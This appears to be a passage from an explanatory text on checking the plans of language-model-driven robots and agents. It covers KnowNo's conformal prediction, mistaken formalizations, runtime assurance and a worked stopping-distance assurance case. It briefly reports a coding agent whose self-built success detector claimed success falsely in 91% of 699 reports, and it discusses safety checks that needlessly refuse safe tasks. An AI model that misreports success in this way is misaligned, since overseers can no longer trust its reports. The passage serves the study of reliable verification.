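A plan can pass every formal check and still be wrong because the request was ambiguous. If a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot can lift either. It should probably ask which one the user means, but it would not be very useful if it asked about everything.

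Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, address this with KnowNo, which uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. The language model proposes up to four next steps, and KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

These probabilities may be poorly calibrated, so KnowNo first collects *N* example situations in which a person has marked the right option. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. If ε is the acceptable rate of failure, KnowNo sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

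⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose nine examples have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, *q* is the eighth score, 0.70, and KnowNo keeps options with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

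| Request | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | All other options | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Asks which bowl |
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Acts |

The method works because, if a new situation comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of scoring no higher than the eighth example, in which case KnowNo keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, plans based on GPT-3.5 and on Google's PaLM 2 were each right 87% of the time, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM 2.

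For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the step where the right option got its lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. The robot can end up asking for help very often. When a robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, it asked at least once in 92% of trials.

The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. In the kitchen test, the robot with PaLM 2 completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were right. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the person gives the right answer. The guarantee no longer applies if the robot moves to a kitchen unlike the ones in its examples. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so a robot could meet an 85% target while usually failing at a rare and dangerous kind of request.

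An agent that lacks a fact about the world may be able to check it directly instead of asking. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) describes a method in which an agent commits to a plan only when each precondition is a fact it has established or follows from such facts. The agent's inference rules never produce a false conclusion, but they can miss a true one, causing the agent to make an unnecessary query or reject a good plan.

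### When the checker's model is wrong

Every formal guarantee so far depends on a description of the world, and that description may be wrong. In one test that Li and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language, and 94.4% of its translations had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A sound validator would accept a correct plan for the wrong problem. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how feedback from a planner can locate a fact missing from a translation and make the problem solvable again. This doesn't help when the translation has a solution but describes a different problem.

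Tests of the result can be wrong too. An audit of robot simulations found a checker that counted a bottle knocked off a table as a bottle placed in a bin. In another experiment, a coding agent built its own success detector from 16 trials. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were false.

One response is to measure how often approved plans succeed in practice. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a learned model predicts the result of a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. With a good predictor, every plan the robot executed was correct, compared with 93% for the planner alone. With a weaker predictor, the system couldn't verify 38% of the plans in the time allowed and executed them anyway. These unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time and the verified ones 59%, so users could learn almost nothing from the check about whether a plan would succeed.

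A second response is to use checks that don't share the same mistakes. Li and colleagues describe a study of robotic endoscopy in which recorded data suggested that a new way of combining controllers would work, but it failed in all 16 physical trials. An emergency stop, which didn't rely on the check against recorded data, ended each trial and limited the consequences.

### Open-ended tasks and harmful plans

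Critics of formal checks also point out that many tasks have no agreed preconditions. Nobody can write down everything that must be true before a robot can "make the living room nice for guests". *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) makes a similar objection to safety rules in temporal logic, which require designers to list every dangerous condition in advance.

Some parts of a task can be checked even if the task isn't fully specified. If a robot is asked to make a room look nice, the result is a matter of taste, but we can still check whether the robot can lift the sofa. Kambhampati and colleagues applied this idea to travel planning, with separate critics for hard limits such as the budget and for common-sense preferences such as a variety of attractions. The success rate rose roughly sixfold, from only 0.7% for the best earlier method with GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues add that small,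 stable requirements, such as speed limits and forbidden areas, are easier to specify and enforce than the intent of a new instruction. These requirements are often the most important ones for safety.

A feasible plan can still be harmful. A robot may well meet the preconditions for knocking a shelf onto someone, and a validator that checks only grippers and doors would approve the plan. Feasibility checks therefore can't replace rules about harm or about who may authorise an action.

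*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most runtime checks look for immediate dangers such as collisions. A command can pass these checks and still make the journey impossible to complete, for instance by using too much of the remaining budget. A system that promises to deliver medicine safely needs to check both for immediate dangers and for whether it can still complete the delivery.

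### The price of checking

Checks take time but sometimes save it. The largest model that Xu and colleagues tested was faster with feedback during and after reasoning, averaging 116 seconds per task instead of 132, because the system stopped it as soon as it had a valid plan. But in the household simulator, the same method used about six times as many tokens. *SokoBench* (2026), a test based on a box-pushing puzzle, found that models with access to planning programs were considerably slower than models that only reasoned.

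A check can also reject work that the agent should have done. Li and colleagues cite evidence that blocking a software agent's unsafe actions can stop it from completing its tasks. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks in its tests, but these were of only ten kinds, too few to conclude that needless refusals are rare. Developers can measure needless refusals with paired tasks like those in AgentAbstain.

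Formal checks are easiest to justify for actions that are hard to undo. An agent can draft an email without one, since the user can edit the draft. Before the agent sends the email, cancels a flight or moves a robot arm near someone, a check may be worth a few seconds' delay and an occasional unnecessary question.

### An assurance that someone can check

Engineers in safety-critical fields use *assurance cases*, which *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes as structured arguments that a system satisfies explicit safety claims. The delivery robot's promise to stop can take the same form. "Near" needs a definition, and the calculation has to allow for a person who is walking towards the robot. If the person moves at speed *u*, the distance the two cover before the robot stops is

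*D* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*)

With the robot limited to 1 metre per second and the same reaction time and braking rate as before, it travels 0.83 metres in 1.17 seconds before stopping. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.75 metres in that time. The total is 2.58 metres, so the old sensor's 1.2-metre range is too short. A sensor with a 3-metre range leaves a margin of 0.42 metres.

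| Part | Content (with invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the ground-floor corridors, the robot will stop before it touches a person who approaches from the front |
| Evidence | The motor controller rejects speeds above 1 m/s. In tests with the heaviest permitted load, the robot always reacted within 0.5 seconds and slowed by at least 1.5 m/s every second. The sensor detected a person at 3 metres in all 300 trials |
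| Conditions | Dry, level floor. Clean sensor. Load within the limit. Person visible from 3 metres away and walking no faster than 1.5 m/s |
| What would void it | A wet floor, a heavier load, worn brakes, a person who runs or steps out of a doorway just ahead, or an untested change to the sensor, brakes or stopping software |

Even after detecting people in 300 trials without a miss, the sensor could miss as many as 1% of people, at the usual 95% confidence level. The trials also need to include people who are crouching or using wheelchairs if the robot will meet them.

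The robot can monitor some of the conditions itself. If it detects a heavy load or a dirty sensor, it should slow down or stop, and tell staff that the assurance no longer holds. It can't see behind a closed door, so the hospital might set a lower speed limit near doorways. Replacing the language model wouldn't void the assurance, as long as the new model can't raise the speed limit or delay the brakes.
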